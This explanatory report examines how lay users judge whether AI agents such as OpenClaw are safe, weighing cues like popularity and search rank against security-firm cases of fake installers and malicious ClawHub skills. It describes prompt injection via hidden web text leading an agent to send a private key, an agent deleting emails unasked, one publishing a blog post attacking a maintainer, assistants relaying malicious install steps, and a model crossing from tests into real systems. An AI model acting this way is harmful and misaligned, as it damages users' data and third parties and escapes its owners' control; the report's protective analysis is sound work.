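# How people judge whether an AI agent is safe to install, and where their rules of thumb fail

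## What a person agrees to when installing an AI agent

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks on its own, such as reading files, sending messages or running commands. OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, appeared in November 2025 and runs on the user's own computer. Some months later the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now maintains it, reported 4.5 million new "claws" (its word for individual agents) a week. The project has more than 360,000 stars, a kind of public bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of the people it is meant for are lay users, who have no training in software or security.

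People who install an AI agent have to judge whether it is safe, but few can inspect it. The rest infer safety from visible cues, such as a familiar name, a star count, a place in a store, or a good first trial. How far they can rely on a cue depends on what they are handing over to the agent.

### The agent, its add-ons and its reach

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a small program with a fixed job, such as writing a file or sending an email. In the paper's running example, a user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent software combines its standing instructions, stored notes about the user (such as their home town), descriptions of the available tools, and the request into one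 long text. It sends this text to the language model, whose output names a tool to use, here a weather service. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model, whose next output calls for a spreadsheet file. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

A skill is an add-on that teaches the agent a new kind of task. OpenClaw's documentation describes it as a folder containing a file of written instructions, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. Pirch and colleagues explain that a skill describes how to reach a goal, though it is commonly mistaken for a fixed sequence of actions. The model picks the tools when it carries out the task, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. The scripts, however, can run on the computer without the model examining them.

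A connector links the agent to an outside tool or account, often through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). OpenClaw's threat model lists MCP servers as external tool providers. A marketplace is a public site where people find and install skills, connectors or whole agents, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub.

An agent's reach is everything it can read, change, spend or send with the access it has. OpenClaw's trust page and its other documentation give a fair idea of how far that goes on a typical personal computer:

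- the user's files, including documents, photos and code;
- any command the user could type, which covers installing and deleting software;
- messages in the user's name through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord, Slack and similar services;
- any web address;
- whatever accounts the user connects, along with the passwords or keys that open them;
- scheduled tasks, which run when nobody is watching.

An agent can combine these powers. According to OpenClaw's current *Security* page, an agent with access to messaging can by default send messages across conversations and services, so something it reads in one chat can end up in another. Everyone who can message the same agent shares its powers. The product is meant to work this way. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, who handles security and trust for the project, as saying that the usefulness of agents "requires punching holes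 through every boundary we spent decades building".

Setting up an agent gives people little sense of how much access they are giving it. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes how version 2.0 shortened installation by detecting what the computer already has. OpenClaw's announcement lists existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, access keys and local models, and invites people to finish the set-up by talking to the agent. Its first example is an agent that watches one inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a message when homework is due. A person who installs OpenClaw for that purpose may well give it access to much more than one inbox.

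### Three sources of harm

A person may install an agent or skill that a dishonest publisher designed to steal or destroy. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) adds a variant in which the publisher is honest but an attacker has stolen the publisher's account. It cites Axios, a widely used software component. An attacker took over the maintainer's publishing credentials and released a version that fetched a remote-control program. ClawHub has also hosted malicious skills, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found some there between February and May 2026.

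Prompt injection can compromise an agent even when its publisher is honest. It is text placed in a web page, email or file that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack that hides instructions in white text on a white page. When the user asks the agent to read the page, the hidden text is passed to the model, and the agent may follow an instruction to send off a private key. Letting only the owner message the agent gives little protection because, according to OpenClaw's *Security* documentation, any search result, email or attachment the agent reads can still carry such instructions.

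An honestly made agent can also overstep its instructions with no attacker anywhere. In one case that Zheng and colleagues describe, a user asks the agent to organise old emails; the agent classes a large number of them as expired and deletes them without asking. Willison (2026) relays a stranger case. A volunteer who helps maintain a software library rejected a contribution from an agent apparently running on OpenClaw, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. (It counts as overstepping only if the owner had not asked for anything of the kind.)

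An agent with no malicious code in it can still do damage. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected a live copy of OpenClaw to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and local files, and wrote twelve scenarios that could end in a leak or an irreversible loss. When nobody had tampered with the agent beforehand, it carried out the harmful action without pausing to confirm in 10.0% to 36.7% of runs, depending on which of four language models it used. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke harm, and stronger models have come out since, so these are not rates for everyday use.

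Most of the familiar cues help a person judge only the publisher's honesty. A known name, many stars, a badge or public source code may indicate who made the agent, or what the package contained when somebody checked it. These cues are little help in predicting how the agent will later respond to an email containing malicious instructions, or how it will interpret the word "organise". OpenClaw's developers advise users to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit what a manipulated model could do.

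### Why an agent is unlike an ordinary app

An ordinary app responds to a button press by running code written in advance, but plain language determines much of what an agent does. Safety rules are often written in plain language too. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw-style agents keep their identity and many of their guardrails in text files that the model reads along with everything else. The model may not follow these rules, and later text can override them. Text cannot override a restriction in the surrounding software, such as the removal of the tool for deleting files.

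The agent also takes in material from strangers as part of its normal work. An email app does too, but it only displays a message, while an agent can act on what the message says. Pirch and colleagues examined four such agents (OpenClaw and three relatives, one built with security as its main aim) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same model input. Nothing in that arrangement reliably marks the owner's request as an instruction and a web page as only something to read.

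An agent can also change after installation. Like ordinary apps, OpenClaw gets updates, and it gets them often, with 106 releases in the 230 days before its seven-week pause for version 2.0. Skills are updated separately, and by default OpenClaw picks up an edited skill file in the middle of a session. The agent also rewrites some of its own instructions, which ordinary apps rarely do. It records what it learns about its owner in a memory file, can revise the files that describe its role, and loads all of these files at the next session.

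Wang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker tampers with an agent's memory, skills or identity files. The average rate of harmful actions rose from 24.6% to 74.4% after tampering with memory, 68.3% after tampering with skills and 64.3% after tampering with the identity files. When they told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files, successful tampering fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But legitimate updates, which had always gone through before, now went through at most 13.2% of the time, depending on the model. It is hard to let an agent learn its owner's habits without also letting an attacker influence what it learns, and a judgement made at installation covers only the agent as it was then.

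### Folk heuristics and the lens model

People deciding whether to install an AI agent apply rules they formed for other software. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight "folk models", or everyday theories, among home computer users. Four were about viruses and other malware, and four were about the hackers who break into computers. People used these theories to choose security software, to decide which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring advice. For example, someone who believes hackers target only the rich has a reason to skip precautions. Wash argued that botnets, networks of hijacked computers, are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in these theories, so many owners see no need to protect themselves.

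Such thinking produces what this report calls folk heuristics, the informal rules that people without expert knowledge use to judge safety, such as "many people use it, so it is safe". Wash's work and Wash and Rader's later *Too Much Knowledge?*, a survey of a large representative sample of American internet users, both studied home computers long before anyone could install an agent. Lay users of agents plausibly reason in a similar way, but neither work tested this. A folk heuristic can be good or bad, and some crude ones work well.

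The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model helps show when a rule of thumb works, because it separates a cue from how people use it. A person who cannot observe a quality directly, such as a stranger's honesty, judges it through cues, as if through a lens. Each cue has a strong or weak connection to the quality, and the person gives each cue some weight. The judgement is more accurate when the weights match the strength of the connections more closely.

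Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, apply this to AI in their Trustworthiness Assessment Model. On one side is a system's actual trustworthiness, on the other the trustworthiness a person perceives, and cues connect the two. An accurate judgement needs four things. The cue must be relevant, meaning that it really goes with trustworthiness; it must be available; the person must detect it; and the person must then give it suitable weight. (Cue validity, how well a cue separates safe agents from unsafe ones, is the same idea as relevance with safety as the quality in question.)

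People can rely on a cue that doesn't show whether a system is trustworthy. Schlicker and colleagues' example is a humanlike manner, which tends to raise trust although a developer can give it to any system, good or bad. People can also miss a valid cue, such as important information behind a link that hardly anyone notices. Even when all the cues are easy to see, people can weigh them badly. Lay people, for example, seem to give a handful of their own experiences more weight than the results of large-scale testing.

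In the model, actual trustworthiness also depends on what the person needs, so an agent that is safe enough for a hobbyist with a spare laptop may be unsafe for a bookkeeper. The model also describes how one person's judgement becomes a cue for the next person. It is conceptual and gives no numbers, and Schlicker and colleagues report no experiment of their own for it.

### How much a cue should change the estimate

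Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change a cue deserves:

**posterior odds of "unsafe" = prior odds of "unsafe" × likelihood ratio**

**likelihood ratio = share of unsafe agents that show the cue ÷ share of safe agents that show it**

Odds compare the chance that a skill is unsafe with the chance that it is safe. If 5 skills in 100 are unsafe, the prior odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of safe skills and 60% of unsafe ones carry a certain badge. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 90, or about 0.67. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 0.035, a probability of 3.4%. The badge lowers the risk from 5% to 3.4%, a smaller drop than most people would guess from knowing that 90% of safe skills have one. A missing badge would be more informative, because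 40% of unsafe skills lack it compared with 10% of safe ones. The ratio is then 4, and the risk rises to about 17%.

A ratio of 1 means the cue is equally common among safe and unsafe agents, so it doesn't help tell them apart, even if it feels reassuring. If dishonest publishers work harder than honest ones to acquire a cue, the ratio goes above 1 and the cue becomes a warning. The ratios for several cues can be multiplied only if the cues are independent among safe agents and also among unsafe ones. For example, a friend's recommendation adds almost no evidence if it is based on the agent's many stars.

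To use the formula, a user also has to decide what "unsafe" means. A badge might have a ratio of 0.67 if "unsafe" means that the publisher is dishonest, but a ratio close to 1 if it means that the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, because agents that are easily steered by planted text would earn the badge about as often as agents that resist it. For most cues, nobody has measured the two shares, so a user can only estimate whether the ratio is far from 1 and whether it is above or below 1.

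A person can make a mistake by installing an unsafe agent or by refusing a safe one. Refusing a safe agent means losing its benefits, such as homework reminders, and advice that considers only the first mistake would have people install nothing. If a safe agent brings a benefit B and an unsafe one does harm H, installing is worthwhile on average when the odds that the agent is unsafe are below B ÷ H. In the example, where the agent has a 3.4% chance of being unsafe, the harm must be less than about 28 times the benefit. An agent confined to a spare laptop and a new email account could pass that test. The same agent, with the same badge on its page, could easily fail if it had free access to the family computer and a payment account.

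## Which cues lay users are known to rely on

No published study appears to have watched lay users choose an AI agent, a skill or a connector. The evidence on the cues they rely on is thin and comes mostly from interviews and surveys, many of them about chatbots. The cue with the most evidence is popularity. In the study whose participants were closest to lay users, most said they had picked the tool that everyone else seemed to be using, and most of those took its popularity as a sign of better security.

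### How close researchers have come to watching the choice

Several studies gave people an agent that the researchers had already chosen. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 students work with a general-purpose agent. All of them had used ChatGPT, and none had used OpenClaw or anything like it. The study examined how far they trusted the agent with tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility, a question that arises after the decision to install. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a usability study of commercial agents, found that some participants were reluctant to give the agent their account login details.

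In the experiment in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026), paid participants recruited through the website Prolific installed Outer Limits, a new AI assistant for Reddit that runs as a Chrome extension, while logged in to their own Reddit accounts. But the study required them to install it, and they had no second extension to compare it with. The researchers varied how many functions the assistant had and whether it gave reasons for its output, then measured trust. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), people decided what data an imagined future assistant could use, so they had no real files at stake.

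Evidence of how people show trust in conversational AI in real settings is also scant, according to *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). In that study, use and appreciation surged at the start because people felt able to do more, and failures did little to lower their opinion. These results go against the usual assumption that people adopt a system once it seems reliable. If agents have the same effect, some people may install one without checking any safety cues.

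### Popularity, usefulness and price

*Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 people in the United States about how they had chosen their AI tools. Participants were aged 25 to 74, and 18 of them used their main tool at least once a day. Most used ChatGPT or Gemini, and three named Alexa+. They needed no technical background, and the recruitment advertisement did not mention security or privacy, so that people would not arrive with those subjects in mind.

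Popularity was the main factor for 14 of the 21 participants. One man had gone by what was "out there and being talked about". Ten of the 14 also treated popularity as a sign of stronger security and privacy. Another participant, who said he would avoid a name that looked suspicious, reasoned that if a tool as big as ChatGPT gave him trouble, it would give everybody trouble. That reasoning makes some sense for a data leak at a large company, which would affect millions of customers and make the news. It makes less sense for an agent on a person's own computer, where the harm depends on which accounts that person connected and which emails the agent happened to read.

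Usefulness for the task came next, with 12 mentions, and price had seven. Seven people said, without being prompted, that they considered security or privacy when choosing. Ten said the information they needed was missing or unusable at that point, which may be why people have to rely on popularity instead.

Ten people out of 21 is 48%, but with a sample this small, the share among all such users could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 68%, even if the sample were random. The participants were paid volunteers on Prolific, who are not a random sample and probably use AI more than most people do. Still, the interviews show that the inference from "popular" to "secure" is common enough to come up repeatedly in a small group that nobody had prompted to think about security.

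*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) seems to point the other way. In this survey of university students, perceived expertise was among the strongest predictors of trust, and reputation did not predict it significantly. The two results are compatible because every student was rating the same famous product, so its reputation had little room to vary, and because trusting a tool already in use is different from choosing one out of many.

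Two smaller studies concern agents directly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants discussed an agent that would handle their household energy choices. Most liked the idea, but they had doubts about agents from providers with a stake in the outcome, such as energy suppliers. At first, they all preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. The web-agent users in *PrivWeb* (2025) generally had not examined privacy policies. They judged the agent by their own experience of using it. Those who had seen similar software fail to protect privacy tended to see these agents as particularly risky.

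### What OpenClaw users write on Reddit

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence about a real personal agent. It draws on 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its two earlier names. Screening for first-person accounts of using the agent, or trying to, left 187,479. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then picked an excerpt from each and labelled the human value at stake (one of 21, such as security or affordability), the part of the agent involved, whether the agent met or failed the value, and any consequence the writer described. Further exclusions left 73,093 posts.

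Only a minority of the posts were about safety. Roughly 7,200, a tenth of the total, concerned what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Of these, 2,425 mentioned a consequence, most often exposure to risk (719 posts). About 72% of all posts concerned whether the agent worked, what it could do on its own, or what it cost.

Ma and colleagues report that the risks described in those posts mostly concerned access the writer had granted at setup, and much less often damage the writer had suffered. One user was afraid to connect OpenClaw to company data. Another had put it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. Access is the right thing to worry about, since what an agent can access limits the harm it can do. But other users kept giving the agent more access, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it.

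To learn how people described risk, one researcher read a random sample of 20 excerpts for each of twelve combinations of value and consequence. Only one combination paired access with risk, so the finding about access rests on far fewer than 73,093 posts. No one checked whether a second reader would find the same theme. The label covers both harm that had happened and harm that a writer "clearly anticipated", so the count of 719 doesn't separate the two. People who lost something serious may also have left the forum without writing about it.

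The machine labelling is good on common categories and weaker on rare ones. Six people, working in pairs, checked the labels on 400 posts and agreed with the model 90.0% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the kind of label. A score that weights rare and common categories equally was only 0.604 out of 1 for the consequences. Exposure to risk is a rare category, at 1,026 of the 44,767 posts that had any consequence. The checkers also saw the model's answer before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. Ma and colleagues had used the same 400 posts to develop the labels, and they say these figures do not estimate the error across the whole collection.

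How far do these Reddit users stand for lay users? Not very far, in my​ reading of the posts that Ma and colleagues quote.

In one post, the writer counts 14 published vulnerabilities and tells owners to "bind to localhost", advice most people would not understand. Other posts clearly come from beginners, such as the request for "Openclaw for non-techie", but nobody has counted how many. Ma and colleagues describe the writers as early adopters. They could not tell many posts by one person from single posts by many people, so every percentage is a share of posts, not people. The study also leaves out anyone who follows an installation guide and never visits a forum. Such people have probably thought less about access than those who post, so the study likely overstates how well lay users understand where the risk lies.

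The study also provides little evidence about cues, because Ma and colleagues recorded what people valued and what happened to them, but not which cues persuaded them to install. Some posts do show people weighing the difficulty of installation before they had formed any view of the agent.

### Two surveys of people who already use AI

Du (2026), in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw, recruited from an online survey platform and communities interested in AI tools. Of the respondents, 59.2% had a postgraduate degree. Students made up 42.2% of the sample and the rest were academics or industry professionals, so these were educated early users. Du fitted a model in which beliefs about the agent shape feelings, and feelings shape the intention to use it. Each coefficient is the expected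 change in one measure, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation.

A favourable attitude had a coefficient of 0.49 on intention, and distrust had −0.22. The strongest influence on attitude was the belief that OpenClaw is better than the alternatives (0.32), followed by its apparent intelligence (0.27) and its fit to the person (0.21). Perceived risk had the largest coefficient on distrust (0.28), followed by privacy concern (0.24) and difficulty understanding how the agent works (0.19). Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives a rough comparison. A one-step rise in perceived advantage goes with a rise of about 0.16 in intention (0.32 × 0.49), which is about two and a half times the size of the fall of about 0.06 that goes with the same rise in perceived risk (0.28 × 0.22).

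That comparison applies to continued use of OpenClaw, because that is what Du asked about. People who had decided not to install it because of the risk could not take part, which probably makes risk look less important than it is. Du collected all the answers at one time, so the model cannot show that beliefs came first; people may come to believe an agent is safe because they enjoy using it. Du did not ask about stars, store listings or recommendations, and suggests adding social influence in later work.

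Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 people in the United States in December 2024 for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. In the paper, "conversational agents" means chatbots, and "safety" means freedom from discriminatory, false or offensive output, not protection from stolen passwords or deleted files. They statistically grouped the respondents by their answers into 37 "Hesitant Skeptics", 42 "Cautious Trusters" and 44 "Confident Adopters".

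The groups differed most in how often their members used chatbots. Compared with other people, frequent users had about a quarter of the odds of being Hesitant Skeptics (odds ratio 0.271) and three times the odds of being Confident Adopters (2.999). With only 123 people, the survey could reliably detect odds ratios above 2.9 or below 0.35, so the second result is barely above the threshold. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a similar pattern for delegation. People who had already used AI for a task had 1.42 times the odds of wanting more of it automated, and higher trust was associated with about three times the odds.

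Familiarity might create trust, or trusting people might use chatbots more. A later experiment at least partly supports the first explanation. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people to look for problematic or unfair chatbot responses. Participants' trust rose whether or not they found a problem, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*.

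### What phone apps add

Research on phone apps is older and deals more directly with installing. In *Measuring user confidence in smartphone security and privacy*, Chin, Felt and colleagues (2012) interviewed smartphone users about what they were willing to do on their phones and how they chose apps. The users considered price, ratings and reviews, among other things. One of their main fears was having the phone stolen, which no cue on an app's page can help with.

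Huang (2023) surveyed 1,011 people to develop a 14-item scale of smartphone security behaviour. *Evaluating User Behavior in Smartphone Security* divides the behaviours into technical strategies, such as resetting the phone's advertising ID, and social ones, such as downloading apps only from an official source. The scale includes reliance on the official store as a recognised habit, but the answers are self-reported.

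Lay users plausibly judge agents by the cues they learned to use for phone apps, such as star ratings, because an agent's page shows many of the same cues. But a phone keeps each app largely separate from the others, so a bad choice often does little harm, and a person can rely on star ratings for years without finding out how poorly they predict safety. A bad choice can do more harm when an agent has access to files, messages and payments.

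### What people say and what they do

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and the reports are not always consistent. In the interviews by Cao and colleagues, 15 of 21 people said they consulted official documents about security and privacy, of whom 13 skimmed them and two had an AI tool summarise them. Yet such information rarely decided which tool people adopted. One woman was reassured by the existence of a privacy policy, regardless of its contents. She said it had made her feel a little better, although she did not understand all of it, got bored and went ahead anyway.

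People asked about security have a reason to sound careful, so they probably overstate how much they read and understate how much they copy others. Someone who chose ChatGPT because friends used it may also come up with the argument that popular tools are safer only when an interviewer asks for reasons. If so, a warning that popular tools can be unsafe would change few decisions, even though popularity drives the choice.

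Technical users report similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 57.0% of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant an agent a permission if they trusted the tool or vendor from experience or reputation. Zheng and colleagues' advice to non-technical owners of OpenClaw is even weaker evidence of what lay users do, because nobody has shown that they follow it. The advice is to install add-ons only from ClawHub, to run a scanner called Skill Vetter, and to be suspicious of exaggerated descriptions or of a timer that requests camera access.

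Researchers could settle much of this with an experiment in which they show lay users a realistic marketplace, randomly vary the star ratings, names, badges and permission requests, and record what people install on a computer that holds something they care about. So far, none of the evidence for the cues in the table below comes from observing people choose an agent.

| Cue | Kind of evidence | Population | Source |
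|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Self-reported, 14 of 21 people | US users of generative AI, mostly chatbots | Cao and colleagues |
| Price | Self-reported, 7 of 21 | The same | Cao and colleagues |
| Privacy policies and other official documents | Self-reported, 15 of 21, mostly by skimming | The same | Cao and colleagues |
| Articles and online communities | Self-reported, 6 of 21 | The same | Cao and colleagues |
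| The provider's motives | Self-reported in discussion | Possible users of an energy agent | *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* |
| A trusted tool or vendor | Self-reported, 57.0% | Software practitioners who use agents | *Let the Agent Do It?* |
| Apparent usefulness and intelligence | Self-reported, linked to intention to continue | 436 OpenClaw users, mostly highly educated | Du |
| Familiarity through frequent use | Self-reported, linked to trust | 123 people in the US, nearly all chatbot users | Tolsdorf and colleagues |
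| What the agent can reach | Self-reported in forum posts | Early adopters of OpenClaw | Ma and colleagues |
| A request for login details | Remarks in observed sessions, with no choice of agent | Participants in a usability study | *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* |
| Ratings and reviews | Inferred from apps, self-reported | Smartphone users | Chin and colleagues |
| An official store | Inferred from apps, self-reported | Smartphone users | Huang |
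| A clean scan or public source code | None in these studies | None | None |

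## A familiar name, a search result or a recommendation

Before they see an agent's store page, most people have heard its name, searched for it, seen someone recommend it or asked a chatbot what to use. Any of these can be a fair guide to who makes the agent. In the cases researchers have traced, the trouble usually began when someone chose a good product but then installed something else that used its name.

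Most of the evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection and count the attacks they catch but not the installations that go well. This evidence shows how a trick works and that people fall for it, but not how often someone who follows a given cue is harmed. Most of the victims the companies describe are developers or people at business customers, and few are clearly lay users.

### A known maker

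Some people in *Let the Agent Do It?* and in the interviews by Cao and colleagues said that a tool's name or its vendor's reputation mattered to them. Attackers' behaviour is indirect evidence that names matter. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers a year of customers' security cases up to 29 June 2026. Of the 38 that really involved AI, 30 were fake versions of AI software, and 26 used the name of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. This shows that the name draws people in, but not that they take it as a sign of safety, since a person who searches for Claude may simply want Claude.

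A known maker has customers to lose, a legal address, and staff who can fix what goes wrong. For example, in spring 2026 attackers were publishing malicious instructions through Claude's chat-sharing feature. When Trend Micro reported this, Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations (*Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*).

An anonymous publisher risks much less. By February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026) had analysed 314 skills from a single ClawHub account that consistently used them to deliver malware. According to Snyk's *How a Malicious Google Skill on ClawHub Tricks Users Into Installing Malware* (2026), ClawHub had recently begun to require that accounts be a week old before they could publish. A publisher who loses such an account can replace it after a week's wait, and copies of skills ClawHub had flagged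 often appeared within hours.

Reputation gives a maker a reason to be honest and careful, but it doesn't make the maker's agent immune to text written by strangers. Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all come from famous companies, and Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports that all three passed on malicious add-ons after searching the web. A well-known maker's agent can also overstep with no attacker involved. By August 2026, as Sophos notes, Anthropic had found three cases in 141,006 test runs in which a model crossed from the test into real systems. (That Anthropic searched for such cases and published them is a point in favour of known makers.)

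### Copies of the name

A genuine Claude installer and a fake one both carry the name "Claude", so the name doesn't help a person tell them apart. The person has to go by where the file comes from.

Newcomers to OpenClaw in early 2026 could hardly know which site was the official one, because the project had just changed its name twice. It started as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in late January and took its present name three days later. In IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026), a researcher at the security company Huntress said that people trying to catch up with new software may turn to unproven installers that look legitimate.

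Huntress's *Malware, from the Outside!* describes one such case. From 2 to 10 February 2026, GitHub hosted a false OpenClaw installer under an account called "openclaw-installer". The page displayed real program code, most of it copied from a project by the internet company Cloudflare, but the download was unrelated to that code and installed software that steals passwords. GitHub took the page down within eight hours of Huntress's report, but an imitation appeared the next day.

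Attackers also copied OpenClaw's website. *OpenClaw: A viral AI assistant and a magnet for infostealer malware and ClickFix trickery* (Intel 471, 2026) describes a close copy that the threat-intelligence company found on 2 March. The copy's address was a garbled version of the agent's original name, and someone had registered that address on 3 February, within days of the agent's last change of name.

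Skills can also borrow familiar names. On 10 February, Snyk described a ClawHub skill called "google" that offered access to Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Its instructions required another program, "openclaw-core", which did not exist, and the download link led to malware. In the same month, OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* identified 40 skills from two accounts, several named after familiar services such as Google Drive, YouTube and Instagram. All 40 sent people to a polished website for a supposedly official OpenClaw tool. The site was offline by 9 February.

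Island investigated the largest operation on record and found about 7,600 malicious repositories (project pages) on GitHub, many of them copies of real projects, from about 6,600 profiles. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. One profile imitated an established developer's page under a name that differed by a single character. Island measured more than 14 million downloads across about 200 of the repositories. That figure covers the whole operation, most of which had nothing to do with AI, and it counts downloads rather than infected users.

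This kind of copying is quick, and it continues. In late March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, and Trend Micro found that attackers set up fake repositories offering the "leaked" program within 24 hours. *Fake ChatGPT and Claude GitHub Downloads Spread Yoba Malware* (Ticong, 2026) reported another set of fake downloads on 29 October.

### A high place in search results

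For a well-known product, the top unpaid search result is usually the official site, so clicking it is mostly a sound habit. An advertisement above it shows only that somebody paid for the placement, but people don't always distinguish the two. One customer quoted in Trend Micro's *InstallFix and Claude Code* had clicked a sponsored link to a fake Claude page and assumed the site was legitimate because Google was advertising it. This is only one person's account, but direct testimony about this reasoning is rare.

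Push Security's *InstallFix* describes how, in March 2026, attackers copied the installation page of Claude Code almost exactly, changed the installation command, and bought advertisements that appeared above the real page. Push Security also reports that, of the lures of this general type it intercepts, people reach four in five through search engines. The company works inside the browser, so it probably sees more lures found through search than attacks that arrive in other ways.

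Graphika's *Malicious Commands* (2026) reports that an advertiser verified by Google ran around 400 advertisements for a fake "ChatGPT Atlas" browser in late 2025. The advertiser was an Estonian company that had been registered since 2019 and had no significant revenue or employees. Google evidently did not check whether the company had a connection with OpenAI. TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex* reports that other attackers were using stolen advertising accounts by August 2026.

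The usual advice is to check the address of the page. Between 8 April and 14 June 2026, Trend Micro tracked a campaign that first used look-alike addresses, and would have failed against anyone who checked carefully. From 6 May the advertisements led to Claude's real website instead, where the attackers had published shared conversations containing false installation instructions. Adding up the company's counts gives about 2,530 visits, of which 626, or a quarter, went to these shared conversations. (Trend Micro calls the visitors "victims", but a visit is not an infection.)

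Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes a customer who fell for it. In July 2026 the customer searched for how to install Claude on a Mac and clicked a sponsored result. It opened a page on the genuine Claude site attributed to "Apple Support", which was a display name the attacker had chosen. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing* (Keverenge, 2026) reports a similar trick on ChatGPT's website. Attackers built a custom chatbot there, called it "Plus 5.6" to sound like a new model, and had it send people to a fake security check. In both cases the address bar showed the real company's site, but the company had not written the page.

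### Friends and online personalities

It is less clear how much people rely on friends when they choose an agent. In the interviews by Cao and colleagues, six of 21 people had consulted articles or online communities, which is only roughly similar to asking a friend. One advantage of a friend's recommendation is that the friend can pass on the exact link they used, so a beginner doesn't have to search and risk false results.

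A friend's recommendation shows that the agent worked for them. It is much weaker evidence that the agent doesn't steal anything, because software that steals passwords works out of sight. Push Security found cloned pages that gave visitors a malicious command to run and sent them to the real Claude site if they clicked on anything else. Someone who ran the command could then carry on as normal and sincerely recommend the tool to a colleague. The friend may also have given the agent far less access than the new user will.

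People may trust an online personality's recommendation because the personality could lose their audience by promoting something harmful, just as a company could lose customers. But this reasoning holds only if the recommendation really comes from that personality. Help Net Security's *Fake ChatGPT and Claude installers on GitHub are dropping Deno RAT malware* (2026) reports that attackers used hijacked YouTube channels to promote fake installers, in videos with more than 50,000 views.

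Attackers can also make a product seem widely talked about. Intel 471 found advertisements on X for an agent called "Clearl AI", which was a cover for malware. The advertisements drew more than a million views between 24 February and 3 March 2026, and automated accounts also promoted the agent. Paid promotion on social media can lead to installations as well as views. The security firm AIR said that a harmless test skill reached about 26,000 agents, and according to Aviatrix, AIR had advertised the skill on Instagram.

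Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, says in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) that people should be wary of anything "pushed through hype rather than official sources". The advice about official sources is more useful than the warning about hype, because OpenClaw itself spread through hype, which therefore does little to distinguish it from its imitators.

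### Chatbots, and agents that choose their own add-ons

The victim in Huntress's February case searched Bing for OpenClaw for Windows, and Bing's AI-written answer linked straight to the fake installer. In an earlier campaign, attackers had manipulated search results to lead people to malicious chatbot conversations. Huntress concluded that this time, putting the malware on GitHub was enough to get Bing's AI to link to it.

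A chatbot can read dozens of pages in a minute and examine files that a lay user could not understand. If it does so before answering, its recommendation could be worth more than a friend's.

An agent can recommend a skill without being asked. In Snyk's illustration of how the fake Google skill would reach a user, the user asks OpenClaw to check their Gmail. The agent replies that it first needs a Google skill and asks whether to go ahead. When the user agrees, the agent downloads the skill from ClawHub, reads its instructions, and tells the user to install the non-existent "openclaw-core", providing a link. The user never visits the skill's page, and the request to install malware comes from an assistant they already trust. Snyk found the skill in real use but gives no count of victims.

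Island tested the searching step on real assistants and published the results on 20 July 2026. Its researchers asked Claude Code to find a free skill for writing cinematic prompts and explain how to install it. Claude Code searched the web, went through a marketplace and opened two repositories. It recommended the harmless one, but it also offered the malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attacker's installation steps, which included clicking past any security warning. In other runs, it looked more closely at the malicious repository, recognised its contents as suspicious and refused to recommend it.

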